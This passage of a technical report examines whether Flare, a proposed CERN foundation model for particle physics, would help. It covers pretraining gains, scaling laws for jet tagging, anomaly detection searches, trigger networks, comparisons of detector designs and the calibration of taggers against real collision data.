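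This gap may be so large partly because the pretraining and test events came from the same simplified Delphes simulation, and both contained ordinary jets as background. A second search used full CMS simulation with pile-up, which EveNet had never seen. It covered 121 combinations of masses for two hypothetical particles, with 1,000 to 10,000 signal events for each. EveNet's average score was about 50% higher with pretraining than without. With pretraining, it also beat XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, by 20%, and TabPFN, a general pretrained model for tables, by 10%. These simpler methods used quantities that physicists had designed by hand. They did as well as EveNet for some masses, and EveNet did not reliably beat them without pretraining.

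Real data can also be scarce, and more simulation cannot fix that. Hsu and colleagues looked for Υ mesons, particles made of a bottom quark and its antiquark, among pairs of muons inside jets in CMS data. Their method had to learn what ordinary muon pairs look like from 10,640 events. The pretrained network found the known particle with a significance of 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published analysis and 1.5 without pretraining. Physicists conventionally require 5 for a discovery. Bhimji and colleagues also found top quarks in CMS data with pretrained networks, while networks trained from scratch had marginal or no sensitivity.

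The type of pretraining matters too, and pretraining without labels can work well for one task and poorly for another. In the top-quark measurement with only 15,000 training events, EveNet reached a precision of 3.88% after pretraining with truth labels, 5.58% with no pretraining, and 6.20% after pretraining without labels (lower is better). For the Υ mesons, pretraining without labels was almost as good as full pretraining with labels.

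The value of these gains depends on why examples are scarce. At the computing prices used earlier for full simulation, generating and simulating another 10 million events costs less than 1,000 francs, so a laboratory can often make more examples. That works less well when only a tiny fraction of events survives the selection, when a search has to cover hundreds of hypotheses, or when the method learns from real collisions.

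### Savings in training

A pretrained network also needs less training for each new task. In the search with 121 mass combinations, EveNet reached its best result in about 1,000 steps, compared with 3,000 when it started from random weights. In the top-quark measurement with larger samples, it needed almost ten times fewer steps. The medium version of OmniLearned needed less than half as many steps for b-tagging.

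These savings do not easily make up for the computing time that pretraining takes. EveNet's pretraining took around 100,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, not counting the simulation, whereas fine-tuning typically takes between a few and tens of hours. If fine-tuning takes 10 hours and training from scratch takes 100, physicists would have to fine-tune the network more than 1,000 times to save as much time as pretraining used. An organisation like CERN, with thousands of physicists and many analyses, might do that. For a single research group, better results on small datasets are the more convincing reason to pretrain.

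Freezing the backbone leaves fewer parameters to train. Mokhtar and colleagues trained a 129-parameter output layer for missing momentum, and it did better than a conventional network with 4,564 parameters. An output layer of this kind was too simple for b-tagging. With thresholds that accept 1% of light jets, it found 74% of the b-jets, compared with 88% for the conventional network.

### How error falls with scale

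Several groups have measured how performance changes as networks and datasets grow. A common description is

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. The researchers fit the other quantities to many small training runs. L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that this type of network cannot get below with the given inputs, however large it becomes.

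An invented example shows how such a curve levels off. Suppose the floor is 0.40, the loss starts at 0.48, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the gap. The loss then falls to 0.44, 0.42 and 0.41. It keeps falling, but each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before and reduces the loss by half as much.

CERN's newsletter article *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports no sign that b-tagging performance is saturating in the study with 7.7 billion jets. If the fitted curve continues, performance would still be improving at a trillion jets, although the sensors' limited resolution must eventually set a limit. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) did identify a performance limit for the energetic jets in a public Delphes dataset, and the networks in that study approached it steadily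 as computing increased.

More detailed inputs can raise the limit, as Vigl and colleagues found with lower-level features. *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports similar results for about 11 billion fully simulated ATLAS jets. Adding detailed track measurements to the particles' momenta improved performance most, and information on electrons, muons and particle-flow objects helped further. The gains were similar at every scale. This supports CERN's ambition to start closer to the raw signals, although the study did not test inputs more basic than tracks and particle-flow objects.

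The network's design also affects where the curve levels off. In *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (2026), Favaro, Plehn and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer levelled off early on one jet dataset, at a worse loss than networks with built-in relativistic symmetry. This weakens the argument that enough data makes such symmetry unnecessary. But *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a large jet model that roughly matched the best published models with built-in physics, except in the strictest selections of top-quark jets. The choice may matter less for b-tagging, because its most useful inputs are track displacements, to which the symmetry contributes little.

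*Predict before you train* also offers the best evidence that such curves are useful for planning. A curve fitted to small networks predicted, to within 1%, the loss of later networks trained with over a hundred times more computing. Networks with a lower pretraining loss performed better after fine-tuning on two standard tagging tests. CERN and Mistral could use the same method to estimate how well a large jet model would perform before paying to train it.

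However, the regular pattern in the ATLAS data begins only after a few hundred million jets. *How to scale your HEP ML models* warns that a fit to fewer jets can look convincing and still give the wrong slope. Most of these fits are also limited to simulated jets. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) describe their fit in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* as the first to use recorded collisions.

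### What this implies for Flare's size and results

According to the newer ATLAS fit in *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times more computing is best spent on about three times as many parameters and three times as many jets. The earlier study, described by Giacalone, suggested spending extra computing almost entirely on more jets. The newer fit is the better guide to how large Flare should be, because it assumes that the network sees each jet only once, whereas the earlier study reused a fixed set of jets.

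If network size and training data grow together, the number of tokens per parameter stays about the same. The 86-million-parameter ATLAS tagger had about 3,800 tokens per parameter and was larger than ideal for a single pass through the data. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would suit a network of at most about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 has.

This suggests that Pierini may have been referring to training effort when he said Flare would have a complexity similar to GPT-3's. Training 2.6 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, half of what GPT-3 needed. In that case, Flare would need far less computing than the earlier estimate suggested, about 4,500 days on a single H100 chip or under two months on a hundred. This is only a rough guide, because a model that handles whole events and many unrelated tasks might need more parameters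 than a tagger.

The evidence gives fairly good reason to expect that a jet model trained on several billion detailed simulated jets in Flare's first phase will beat current taggers, at least in simulation. Those taggers were trained on a few hundred million jets. The model should help most in analyses that have few examples.

It is much less certain whether Flare would beat a specialist model of the same scale. ATLAS has already trained a tagger on 7.7 billion jets, so Flare would need to gain something from combining tasks. *How to scale your HEP ML models* provides some evidence that this is possible. Training a tagger on extra tasks, as ATLAS does with GN2, improved its performance on the main task even with the same amount of computing, but these tasks all concern the same jet. Nobody has shown that learning to reconstruct calorimeter clusters improves b-tagging at this scale, or that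 one network can do both without losing accuracy on either.

The forecast is weakest for the second phase. The jet curves cannot be used to predict how well a network would reconstruct particles from the hits of 200 overlapping collisions, because that task has different inputs and errors, and probably a different floor. Hsu and colleagues compared ways of pretraining EveNet, but their main tests used a single pretraining dataset of 500 million events, so they did not measure how performance would change with ten times more. CERN and Mistral would have to measure a new curve with small versions of the full-event model, using enough data to get past the curve's misleading early part.

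## Flagging unexpected signals and comparing detector designs

Two of the uses that CERN announced for Flare go beyond reconstruction: flagging unexpected signals and evaluating future detector designs.

Physicists have found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. Most searches look for one hypothetical particle at a time. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that this leaves gaps, because nobody can design an analysis for every possibility. Anomaly detection instead looks for anything that differs from most of the data.

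### Rare events and unequal samples

One approach, outlier detection, looks for individual events that are improbable under known physics. A network estimates p<sub>b</sub>(x), the probability density of ordinary events with measurements x, and the anomaly score is 1/p<sub>b</sub>(x). This density is hard to estimate when x contains hundreds of numbers, so physicists often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It learns to reconstruct common events well, so a large error suggests an uncommon one.

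Suppose the two jets in ordinary events have nearly equal transverse momenta, and an autoencoder has to compress both values into one. It can store their average. For jets of 100 and 102 GeV, it outputs 101 for both, and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. For jets of 60 and 140 GeV, it outputs 100 for both, and the error is 3,200. This combination is uncommon, even though each momentum may be common by itself. The autoencoder in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) works on the same principle, but compresses 300 numbers (the momenta of up to 100 particles in a jet) into 12.

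Outlier detection can miss a new particle whose events all look ordinary one by one, even if there are slightly too many of them. Comparing two samples can reveal such a surplus. Suppose 1% of the events in sample A come from a new particle and sample B contains only background. Let p<sub>s</sub> be the density of signal events and r = p<sub>s</sub>/p<sub>b</sub>. The ratio of the two samples' densities is

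(0.99 p<sub>b</sub> + 0.01 p<sub>s</sub>) / p<sub>b</sub> = 0.99 + 0.01r

A classifier trained to tell A from B learns this ratio, or something that rises and falls with it. The ratio is 0.99 where r is 0, 1.09 where r is 10, and 1.99 where r is 100. Because the ratio rises with r, it ranks events in the same order as r, which is the best ranking for separating signal from background. Training the classifier doesn't require truth labels, and physicists don't need to know that the signal fraction is 1%. The method also works if B contains some signal, as long as a larger fraction of A's events are signal.

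The method requires the background to be the same in both samples. If one kind of ordinary event is 5% more common in A, the ratio for those events is 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and the classifier would rank them as highly as events with an r of 5.

Physicists usually define the samples using a mass window. A new particle of 3 TeV that decays into two jets would appear only in events where the combined mass of the jets is close to 3 TeV, so these events form sample A. Events with slightly higher and lower masses form sample B or are used to construct it. The classifier compares the samples using other properties, such as the mass of each jet and its number of prongs (separate cores of energy). Physicists then keep the most signal-like events, look for a peak in the combined mass, and repeat this for other windows. They train the classifier on one part of the data and apply it to another,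 so that it cannot rely on memorised chance fluctuations.

### What the searches found

CMS ran five anomaly detection methods on its 2016–2018 data, each keeping the 1% most anomalous events. This cuts background fluctuations to a tenth, so it improves sensitivity only if more than 10% of the signal survives.

| Method | What it treats as anomalous | Largest local excess |
|---|---|---|
| VAE-QR | jets that an autoencoder restores badly | 2.3σ at 4.9 TeV |
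| CWoLa Hunting | differences between a mass window and its neighbours | below 1.5σ |
| TNT | the same, after an autoencoder has enriched the sample using the other jet | below 1.5σ |
| CATHODE | differences between a mass window and artificial background events | 2.2σ at 2.3 TeV; 2.9σ with b-tagging scores added |
| QUAK | events that resemble a range of simulated signals more than background | 2.6σ at 4.7 TeV |

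None of these excesses reached three standard deviations (3σ), and the two at 2.3 TeV come from variants of one method. CMS also set limits on hypothetical particles whose jets have up to six prongs. Vami reports that no dedicated search covers the same masses for most of these particles. The largest gain was for a heavy particle whose decay produces four top quarks. Anomaly detection could discover it at a production rate 6.4 times lower than the rate needed by an inclusive search, which looks for a peak without selecting unusual jets.

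This breadth reduces sensitivity to any particular signal. Vami calls the loss modest. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reports that the CMS methods generally did at least a factor of two worse than classifiers trained for a known signal, and that for several difficult signals none of them beat the inclusive search. Making up a factor of two in significance takes four times as much data, so anomaly detection is a poor substitute for a dedicated search when physicists know what to look for.

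ATLAS found no significant excess either. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) compared seven mass windows with two background estimates, one from corrected simulation and one from transformed neighbouring events. *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2023) applied an autoencoder to whole events and set limits on peaks in nine kinds of combined mass, such as that of a jet and a photon.

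CMS also tested whether its approach could rediscover a known particle in real data. Top-quark events made up under 1% of the sample, but a large part of the events selected by a classifier that used no truth labels. The researchers then shuffled one input at a time to see which ones affected the score most. From those inputs, they found that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, all consistent with a top quark. The test is encouraging, but CMS had to change the training and the final step of the search because pairs of top quarks form no narrow peak in combined mass.

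### Why an unusual event may mean nothing

Whether an event is an outlier depends on which variable physicists use to describe it. Suppose a quantity y has the density e<sup>−y</sup>, so that values near zero are the most common. If physicists record z = √y instead, the density becomes 2z e<sup>−z²</sup>, which is zero at z = 0, so the same events now appear to be the rarest. Comparing two samples avoids this problem because a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

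The comparison still cannot reveal a difference in a property that physicists left out of the inputs. Adding inputs broadens the search, but the ATLAS Collaboration warns that it also makes training harder and can weaken sensitivity to particular signals. ATLAS used at most three properties of each jet. This would matter for Flare because a backbone may describe each particle with thousands of numbers, and a classifier with only a few signal events to learn from could fail to find the signal among them. Compressing the description would help, but it could discard the unusual part.

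Autoencoders also tend to give complicated events high scores, even when such events are common. Amram and colleagues cite a study in which an autoencoder trained on ordinary jets flagged top-quark jets, but one trained on top-quark jets had difficulty flagging ordinary ones. Newer designs try to correct this by penalising the network for restoring unfamiliar inputs too well.

Detector faults also produce unusual events. Harilal, Park and Paulini (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter*, describe an autoencoder that CMS uses to find these faults, and it has caught problems that the existing monitoring system missed. QUAK reduces the risk of mistaking a fault for a new particle by using simulated signals as a rough guide to what a new particle might look like, but this makes it less able to detect unexpected signals. Physicists can also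 examine the selected events, as CMS did with the top quark. Events from a fault might cluster in one part of the detector or one period of data-taking, whereas a new particle should produce a consistent mass and pattern of decay.

A wide search is also more likely to find something by chance. A fluctuation of 3σ or more has a probability of about 0.00135 in a single test. In 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. Physicists therefore calculate a global significance, which accounts for all the places they looked. They can estimate how often a search raises a false alarm by running the whole search many times on artificial data without a signal. ATLAS generated such data with a network trained on a small random sample of its real events, and found a bias at low masses that its other checks had not fully revealed.

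The most convincing confirmation comes from new data. Amram and colleagues suggest setting aside 20–50% of a fixed dataset for a dedicated follow-up search. If the anomaly search uses 80% and the follow-up 20%, the smaller sample alone reduces the significance by √(80/20), a factor of two. The follow-up makes up for this if it is twice as sensitive. LHC experiments can also use later collisions for the follow-up.

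### Would a pretrained model recognise something new?

A model trained only on known physics may misclassify a new signal as a familiar one. For example, a network might learn to sort jets into b-jets, c-jets, taus and light jets. If an unknown particle then travelled a few millimetres before decaying into a jet, the network would probably classify the jet as a b-jet, because displaced tracks are typical of b-jets. A high b-jet probability would hide the anomaly. The network's internal description of the jet might also omit whatever distinguishes it from a b-jet, if that information never helped with the training task.

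Retraining on real data can solve the problem of fixed categories, because a classifier that compares two samples does not have to choose a familiar label. It can use any difference between them that the backbone has preserved. To guard against lost information, developers could pretrain the network to reconstruct its inputs as well as predict labels, and give the classifier some of the original measurements. They could also leave certain signals out of pretraining and check whether the model finds them. Amram and colleagues recommend that an outside party choose these signals, so that developers cannot tune their methods to them. Statisticians have proved that no single test can detect every possible deviation, which is a good reason to keep running several methods even if Flare works well.

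EveNet, the event model by Hsu and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that a pretrained backbone can help. In the search for Υ mesons described earlier, the network learned from muon pairs with masses above and below that of the Υ, then generated background events for the range in between. A separate classifier compared these with 1,692 real events. The researchers had to correct the generated events to make their masses and momenta consistent. The typical correction was about 12% for the pretrained network and 74% for the one trained from scratch, which helps explain why a clear signal appeared only with the pretrained network. Pairs of muons with the same charge, which a Υ cannot produce, showed no false peak.

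This is a strong result for a small sample, but the researchers knew the particle and its mass in advance. The backbone supplied a better background for an established method rather than flagging the Υ by itself. Supporting existing methods like this seems the most realistic way for Flare to contribute. Its description of events could also serve as input to a statistical test, which Amram and colleagues mention as an early line of research.

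### Selecting anomalies while the detector runs

An anomaly detector cannot find an event that the experiment did not record. The first stage of the CMS trigger cuts the rate from 40 million events a second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most of the trigger's rules look for known types of signal, so it could discard events containing a new particle that fits none of them.

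CMS has therefore added two small networks, both trained on randomly selected real events. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), AXOL1TL reads up to 19 roughly reconstructed objects, such as muons and jets, and takes about 50 nanoseconds. CICADA treats the calorimeter as an 18-by-14-pixel image and takes around 100 nanoseconds. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes CICADA as particularly good at finding events with many low-energy particles that form no clear jets.

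In 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion events. Those that no other trigger selected made up less than 1% of the first stage's total rate. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the pairs of muons that AXOL1TL selected, so the network is not just collecting noise. CMS has not yet searched the collected events for new particles. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that events with more objects tend to get higher scores, so the selection might still miss a new particle that leaves only a few faint traces.

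GELATO, the first ATLAS trigger of this kind, is less far along. Giacalone gives its rate as one event per second at the first trigger stage, compared with a target of 500 per second, and one every ten seconds after the second stage, compared with a target of 10 per second.

A model of Flare's size could not run in a few microseconds, so it would examine events that the triggers had already accepted. It might still help the triggers indirectly. CMS trains CICADA, a small network, to reproduce the scores of a larger autoencoder, and a large physics model could perhaps replace that autoencoder.

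### Comparing detectors that do not exist yet

To compare designs for a future detector, physicists simulate collisions in each one, reconstruct the particles, and see how precisely they can measure jets or missing momentum. The result depends on the reconstruction software as well as the hardware. In *Fine-tuning machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction for new detector geometries in future colliders*, Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2025) note that conventional particle flow has hundreds of adjustable parameters that depend on the detector, and takes a long time to develop. If the software has been tuned for years for one design and only a few weeks for another, the first design may get a better result because of its software rather than its hardware.

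Mokhtar and colleagues tested a faster method with two detector designs for electron-positron colliders. They pretrained a particle-flow network on about 22 million fully simulated events in CLICdet, then fine-tuned it for CLD. Compared with CLICdet, CLD has a magnetic field of 2 tesla instead of 4, a larger tracker and a shallower hadron calorimeter.

The changes partly compensate for each other. Over a tracker of radius L, a particle's path departs from a straight line by about

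s = 0.3 × B × L² / (8p)

where B is the magnetic field and p the momentum, in the same units as before. For a 25 GeV pion, s is 13.5 millimetres in CLICdet, whose tracker has a radius of 1.5 metres, and 13.2 millimetres in CLD, where the radius is 2.1 metres. The two detectors can therefore measure momentum about equally well, if their sensors are equally precise. But the tracks have different curvatures and reach the calorimeter at different distances, and the shallower hadron calorimeter should let more energy escape from the most energetic showers. Software tuned for one detector is not automatically right for the other.

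The table shows how many CLD events the network needed to reach the same result with and without pretraining.

| Result | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Same overall loss | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Same performance on nearly all measures of individual particles | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Jets and missing momentum about as good as with conventional particle flow | 100,000 | at least 1 million |

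With 100,000 CLD events, pretraining improved the jet resolution by 30%. With 4 million, the models with and without pretraining measured jets and missing momentum equally well. More pretraining data also helped. With at least 1,000 CLD events for fine-tuning, the full backbone clearly outperformed versions pretrained on 1 million or 4 million events.

Simulating 900,000 fewer events saves less than 100 francs for a single design at the prices used earlier, but the saving becomes useful when physicists compare hundreds of variants. The larger benefit is probably that the same training procedure can replace much of the manual tuning for each design, which would make comparisons faster and fairer. Some manual work would remain because this network starts from finished tracks and clusters, and someone still has to adapt the software that produces them.

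### A possible bias towards familiar designs

A shared backbone could introduce a new bias into comparisons of detector designs. Suppose that, with ideal software, design A can measure jets with an error of 4.0% and design B with an error of 3.8%. A resembles the detector used in pretraining, so after brief fine-tuning its error is only 0.1 percentage points above the ideal. B uses a calorimeter unlike the one in pretraining, and its error is still 0.5 points above. The comparison gives 4.1% for A and 4.3% for B, so physicists would choose A even though B is the better detector.

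The test with CLD shows that fine-tuning is essential. The backbone's loss on CLD events was 13.84 before fine-tuning and 3.81 after, compared with 5.56 for a network trained from scratch. The two detectors in this test are closely related, both with silicon trackers, tungsten in the electromagnetic calorimeter and steel in the hadron calorimeter. A design with different technology might need far more fine-tuning, or supply measurements that the backbone has no input for.

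Physicists can check for this bias by fine-tuning on more and more events until the results for every design stop improving. They can also train networks from scratch for the most promising designs, if they have the computing resources for the extra simulation. If the ranking of designs changes, the backbone was influencing it. Pretraining on several very different detectors should reduce the problem, though Mokhtar and colleagues did not test this.

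The checks would matter even more if a computer proposed the designs. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest complete detectors based on earlier high-scoring ones, and compared this with reinforcement learning, which improves designs by trial and error. If a biased backbone supplied the scores, either method could drift towards designs whose scores are too high.

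Flare's training data would also differ more from some future detectors' data than CLICdet's data does from CLD's, because Flare would train on proton collisions and CLD is proposed for an electron-positron collider. According to *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, the jet model OmniLearn has transferred to other detectors and types of collision, but only for classifying jets. For reconstruction, Flare would have to adapt to both a new detector and a new type of collision.

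## Where simulation and real data differ, and how a model is checked

Flare could learn errors from its simulated training collisions and repeat them on real ones. ATLAS and CMS already correct for this problem in their own networks by measuring the error in real collisions. This correction works well for a single tagger but is harder when one network produces tracks, jets and particle types together.

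### Where the simulation goes wrong

Hadron formation is among the least certain steps, and generators use different models for it. Pythia describes the force between quarks as a string that breaks into hadrons, while Herwig gathers the quarks and gluons into clusters that decay. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) links this difference to shifts in the number of particles in a jet. Taggers use that number to tell gluon jets from quark jets, so a small shift can affect their results a great deal.

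Simulated calorimeter showers can also have slightly too much or too little energy. ATLAS checks this with isolated charged particles, by comparing the calorimeter's energy with the tracker's momentum in both data and simulation. A small difference can grow during reconstruction. In the invented jet, the 40 GeV cluster contains 25 GeV from the pion. If the real calorimeter reads 3% lower than the simulated one, the cluster comes out at 38.8 GeV. Subtracting the pion's 25 GeV then leaves 13.8 GeV for the neutron instead of 15 GeV, an error of 8%.

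Detectors also age. Radiation damages silicon sensors, which then collect less charge, and makes calorimeter crystals less transparent. The ATLAS strips register a hit only above about 6,200 electrons, so a hit of 6,500 electrons would disappear if damage removed 10% of the charge. Some calorimeter cells stop working. Amram, Anzalone and colleagues (2024), in *Aspen Open Jets*, mapped the particles in real CMS jets and found several of these dead cells. Developers update the simulation, but it can lag behind the real detector.

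Pile-up creates extra hits that can line up by chance and form false tracks. The number of real tracks grows in proportion to the number of collisions, so ATLAS estimates the number of false tracks from any growth beyond that. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration tested how such errors affect networks that identify top-quark jets. In the two networks it examined most closely, false tracks were the largest source of tracking uncertainty at most jet momenta, and the calorimeter's energy scale was the largest source of cluster uncertainty at all jet momenta.

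### How a network learns the simulation's mistakes

A network learns to use any feature that separates the categories in the simulation, whether or not the feature exists in nature. Suppose a pattern of low-energy particles appears in 30% of simulated gluon jets and 10% of simulated quark jets. If both kinds are equally common, the network learns that a jet with this pattern has a 75% chance of being a gluon jet. If the pattern appears in only 15% of real gluon jets, and still in 10% of real quark jets, the true chance is 60%. Testing the network on more events from the same generator would not reveal the error, because the pattern appears in them at the same rates as in the training data.

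Real jets have no truth labels, so researchers imitate the gap between simulation and real data by training a network on one generator and testing it on another. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random signal jet above a random background jet. In *A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees* (2026), three networks trained on Pythia were tested on Herwig. Their AUC fell by 9–10% for separating quark jets from gluon jets, but by only about 1% for identifying top-quark jets. This is probably because a top quark's decay gives its jet three cores of energy in either generator, while the difference between quark and gluon jets depends more on the shower and on hadron formation.

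Such errors can badly distort a measurement. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, trained a large and a small network on Pythia jets and used them to estimate the share of quark jets in a sample. When the true share was 50%, the large network estimated 49.0% for Pythia jets but 29.6% for Herwig jets, and the small network estimated 33.6% for Herwig jets. They trained each network ten times to estimate the uncertainty, which was 0.7 percentage points for the large one. Its error on Herwig jets was about 20 points, almost 30 times as much. The ten copies made the same mistake because they had all learned from the same simulation.

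Gambhir and colleagues found that more complex networks usually classified jets better but depended more on the generator. The ATLAS study of top-quark jets found a similar pattern with full detector simulation. With each network set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the best one had a background rejection of 156, compared with 47 for a simple network that used 15 hand-designed quantities. But the best-performing networks also had the largest uncertainties. Flare would be far larger than any of these networks, so it could have the same problem.

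But a larger network does not always depend more on the generator. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* compares GN2, the current b-tagger, with its simpler predecessor DL1d. The table shows how the share of jets that each tags as b-jets changes when another generator replaces the one used in training. The thresholds are set to accept 70% of b-jets.

| Jets | Herwig shower, DL1d | Herwig shower, GN2 | Sherpa, DL1d | Sherpa, GN2 |
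|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-jets | −1.6% | −1.6% | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| c-jets | −4.9% | −9.6% | −7.7% | −6.2% |
| Light jets | +0.3% | 0.0% | +3.9% | +1.3% |

The ATLAS Collaboration concludes that GN2's complexity has not made it more dependent on the generator. Most of the table supports this, although the shift for c-jets with Herwig has doubled. B-tagging may depend less on the generator than quark/gluon tagging does, because it relies heavily on how far a bottom hadron travels before it decays, which experiments have measured well. Flare's developers would therefore need to test each task separately.

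Replacing Pythia with Herwig changes both the shower and hadron formation. To separate the two effects for background jets, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* compares two shower models within Herwig, then two models of hadron formation within Sherpa. These two effects were the largest theoretical uncertainties for its tagger. Such comparisons give only a rough estimate of the error in real data, because all the generators could be wrong in the same way.

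### Measuring the error in real collisions

ATLAS measures how often a tagger accepts real jets of a known type, then adjusts the simulation to match that rate. It does not try to correct every input that the simulation gets wrong.

The first step is to find b-jets without using the tagger. ATLAS selects events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. About 90% of these events contain a pair of top quarks, and a top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark. ATLAS also uses three control samples with fewer b-jets to estimate how many of the selected jets are not b-jets.

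Suppose this gives 10,000 jets, of which 9,000 are b-jets. The tagger accepts 8,120 jets, and about 20 of these are not b-jets. The efficiency in data is then 8,100/9,000, or 90%. If the simulation predicts 93%, the scale factor is

SF = ε<sub>data</sub> / ε<sub>sim</sub> = 0.90 / 0.93 = 0.968

If the number of b-jets is uncertain by 100, the efficiency is uncertain by about one percentage point. Random fluctuations add only 0.3 points, so the scale factor is 0.968 ± 0.011. In the real measurement, the largest systematic uncertainty also comes from modelling top-quark events.

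Physicists then count each simulated b-jet that passes the tagger as 0.968 jets and each one that fails as 1.43 jets (0.10/0.07), which keeps the total number of jets the same.

Suppose physicists want to know how often a process produces two b-jets, and they find 8,100 events with both jets tagged after subtracting the background. Ignoring other losses, the uncorrected simulation would imply 8,100/0.93², or about 9,370 events. Applying the scale factor gives 8,100/0.90², or 10,000, so the uncorrected result would have been 6% too low. The scale factor has a relative uncertainty of 1.1%, which doubles to 2.2%, or 220 events, because it affects both jets in the same direction. Random fluctuations contribute an uncertainty of 110 events. The combined uncertainty is √(220² + 110²), so the result is 10,000 ± 250 events.

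This example is typical for b-jets. According to *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025), b-jet scale factors usually differ from 1 by less than 5%, but corrections can reach 20% for c-jets and 50% for light jets. ATLAS finds c-jets in W boson decays within top-quark events, and light jets in events with a Z boson. A good b-tagger accepts so few light jets that hardly any are left to study. ATLAS therefore measures a modified tagger that accepts fewer b-jets but about as many light jets, then extrapolates to the normal one. This extrapolation is a leading source of uncertainty.

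### Beyond a single threshold

A scale factor applies only to the tagger and threshold for which physicists measured it. ATLAS has tested a more flexible method, called optimal transport, that directly adjusts outputs like GN2's. Using an older tagger, ATLAS shifted the b-jet, c-jet and light-jet probabilities of simulated b-jets together until their distribution matched real data, while changing them as little as possible. Physicists can then choose a new threshold without repeating the calibration. This is encouraging for a model with many outputs, but ATLAS calibrated only three numbers per jet, whereas Flare's shared description could contain hundreds or thousands.

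Some jets have no suitable real sample, particularly those from hypothetical particles. One solution is to correct the parts of a jet separately. *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025) adjusts the radiation around each core of energy in a simulated jet. The paper tests this by correcting jets simulated with Pythia to look like those simulated with Herwig, and includes the remaining differences in the uncertainty.

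Domain adaptation tries to make a network less sensitive to the mismatch between simulated and real data. One version trains a second network to tell real events from simulated ones using the first network's internal description, and penalises the first network when the second succeeds. Another version gives more weight to simulated events that resemble real data. Gambhir and colleagues tested such weights by treating Herwig jets as real data. For the sample with 50% quark jets, the weights improved the large network's estimate of that fraction from 29.6% to 52.9 ± 0.6%, and the small network's from 33.6% to 47.8 ± 1.7%.

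The researchers describe only the large network as still biased. In this sample, however, the remaining errors are similar, at 2.9 points for the large network and 2.2 for the small one, and the small network passes the test partly because its uncertainty is larger. The small network's advantage is clearer in a second sample with 25% quark jets, where its corrected estimate was 26.8%, compared with 30.5% for the large network.

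With real data, domain adaptation could also remove a difference that physicists want to measure. For example, if the real sample contained more quark jets than the simulation, a method that forced the two to match might treat the difference as a simulation error.

### Errors that spread through a shared backbone

If one backbone is used for every task, a single flaw in it can affect tracks, jet energies and particle types together. The learned particle flow of Mokhtar and colleagues is a small example of this sharing, with the same internal description improving b-tagging, jet energy and missing momentum. They tested it on events from the same simulation as the training data, so the test could not reveal errors in that simulation.

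The total uncertainty of a measurement depends on how its errors are related:

σ² = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub>² + 2 Σ<sub>i<j</sub> ρ<sub>ij</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>

Here σ<sub>i</sub> is the effect of one error on the result, and ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between two errors, from −1 to 1. Three independent errors of 2% give a total of 3.5%. If all three shift the result in the same direction every time, the total is 6%. If one always shifts it the opposite way from the other two, they partly cancel and the total is 2%. Wrongly treating the errors as independent could therefore make the reported uncertainty too small or too large.

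Today's separate programs also share some errors, since most of them use the same tracks. But physicists can change the simulated tracking efficiency and see how each later step responds. If a backbone's internal description is flawed, there may be no obvious cause that they can vary in this way.

A shared backbone could also weaken the calibration. The method for b-jets works because ATLAS can select top-quark events by their electron and muon, independently of the b-tagger. If Flare identified the leptons and b-jets together, using information from the whole event, it might be more likely to identify an electron when the nearby jets looked like typical b-jets. The selected sample would then contain too many b-jets that are easy to tag, and the measured efficiency would be too high. To avoid this, physicists could select the calibration events with separate software.

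The advantage of a single model is that physicists can, for example, lower all simulated calorimeter energies by 1%, run the network again, and see how every output changes and how those changes are correlated. The ATLAS study of top-quark jets used a similar method for individual taggers, shifting particle energies and removing tracks. This method is quick to repeat for a new network and needs no real sample of the signal, but it is generally less precise than a measured scale factor.

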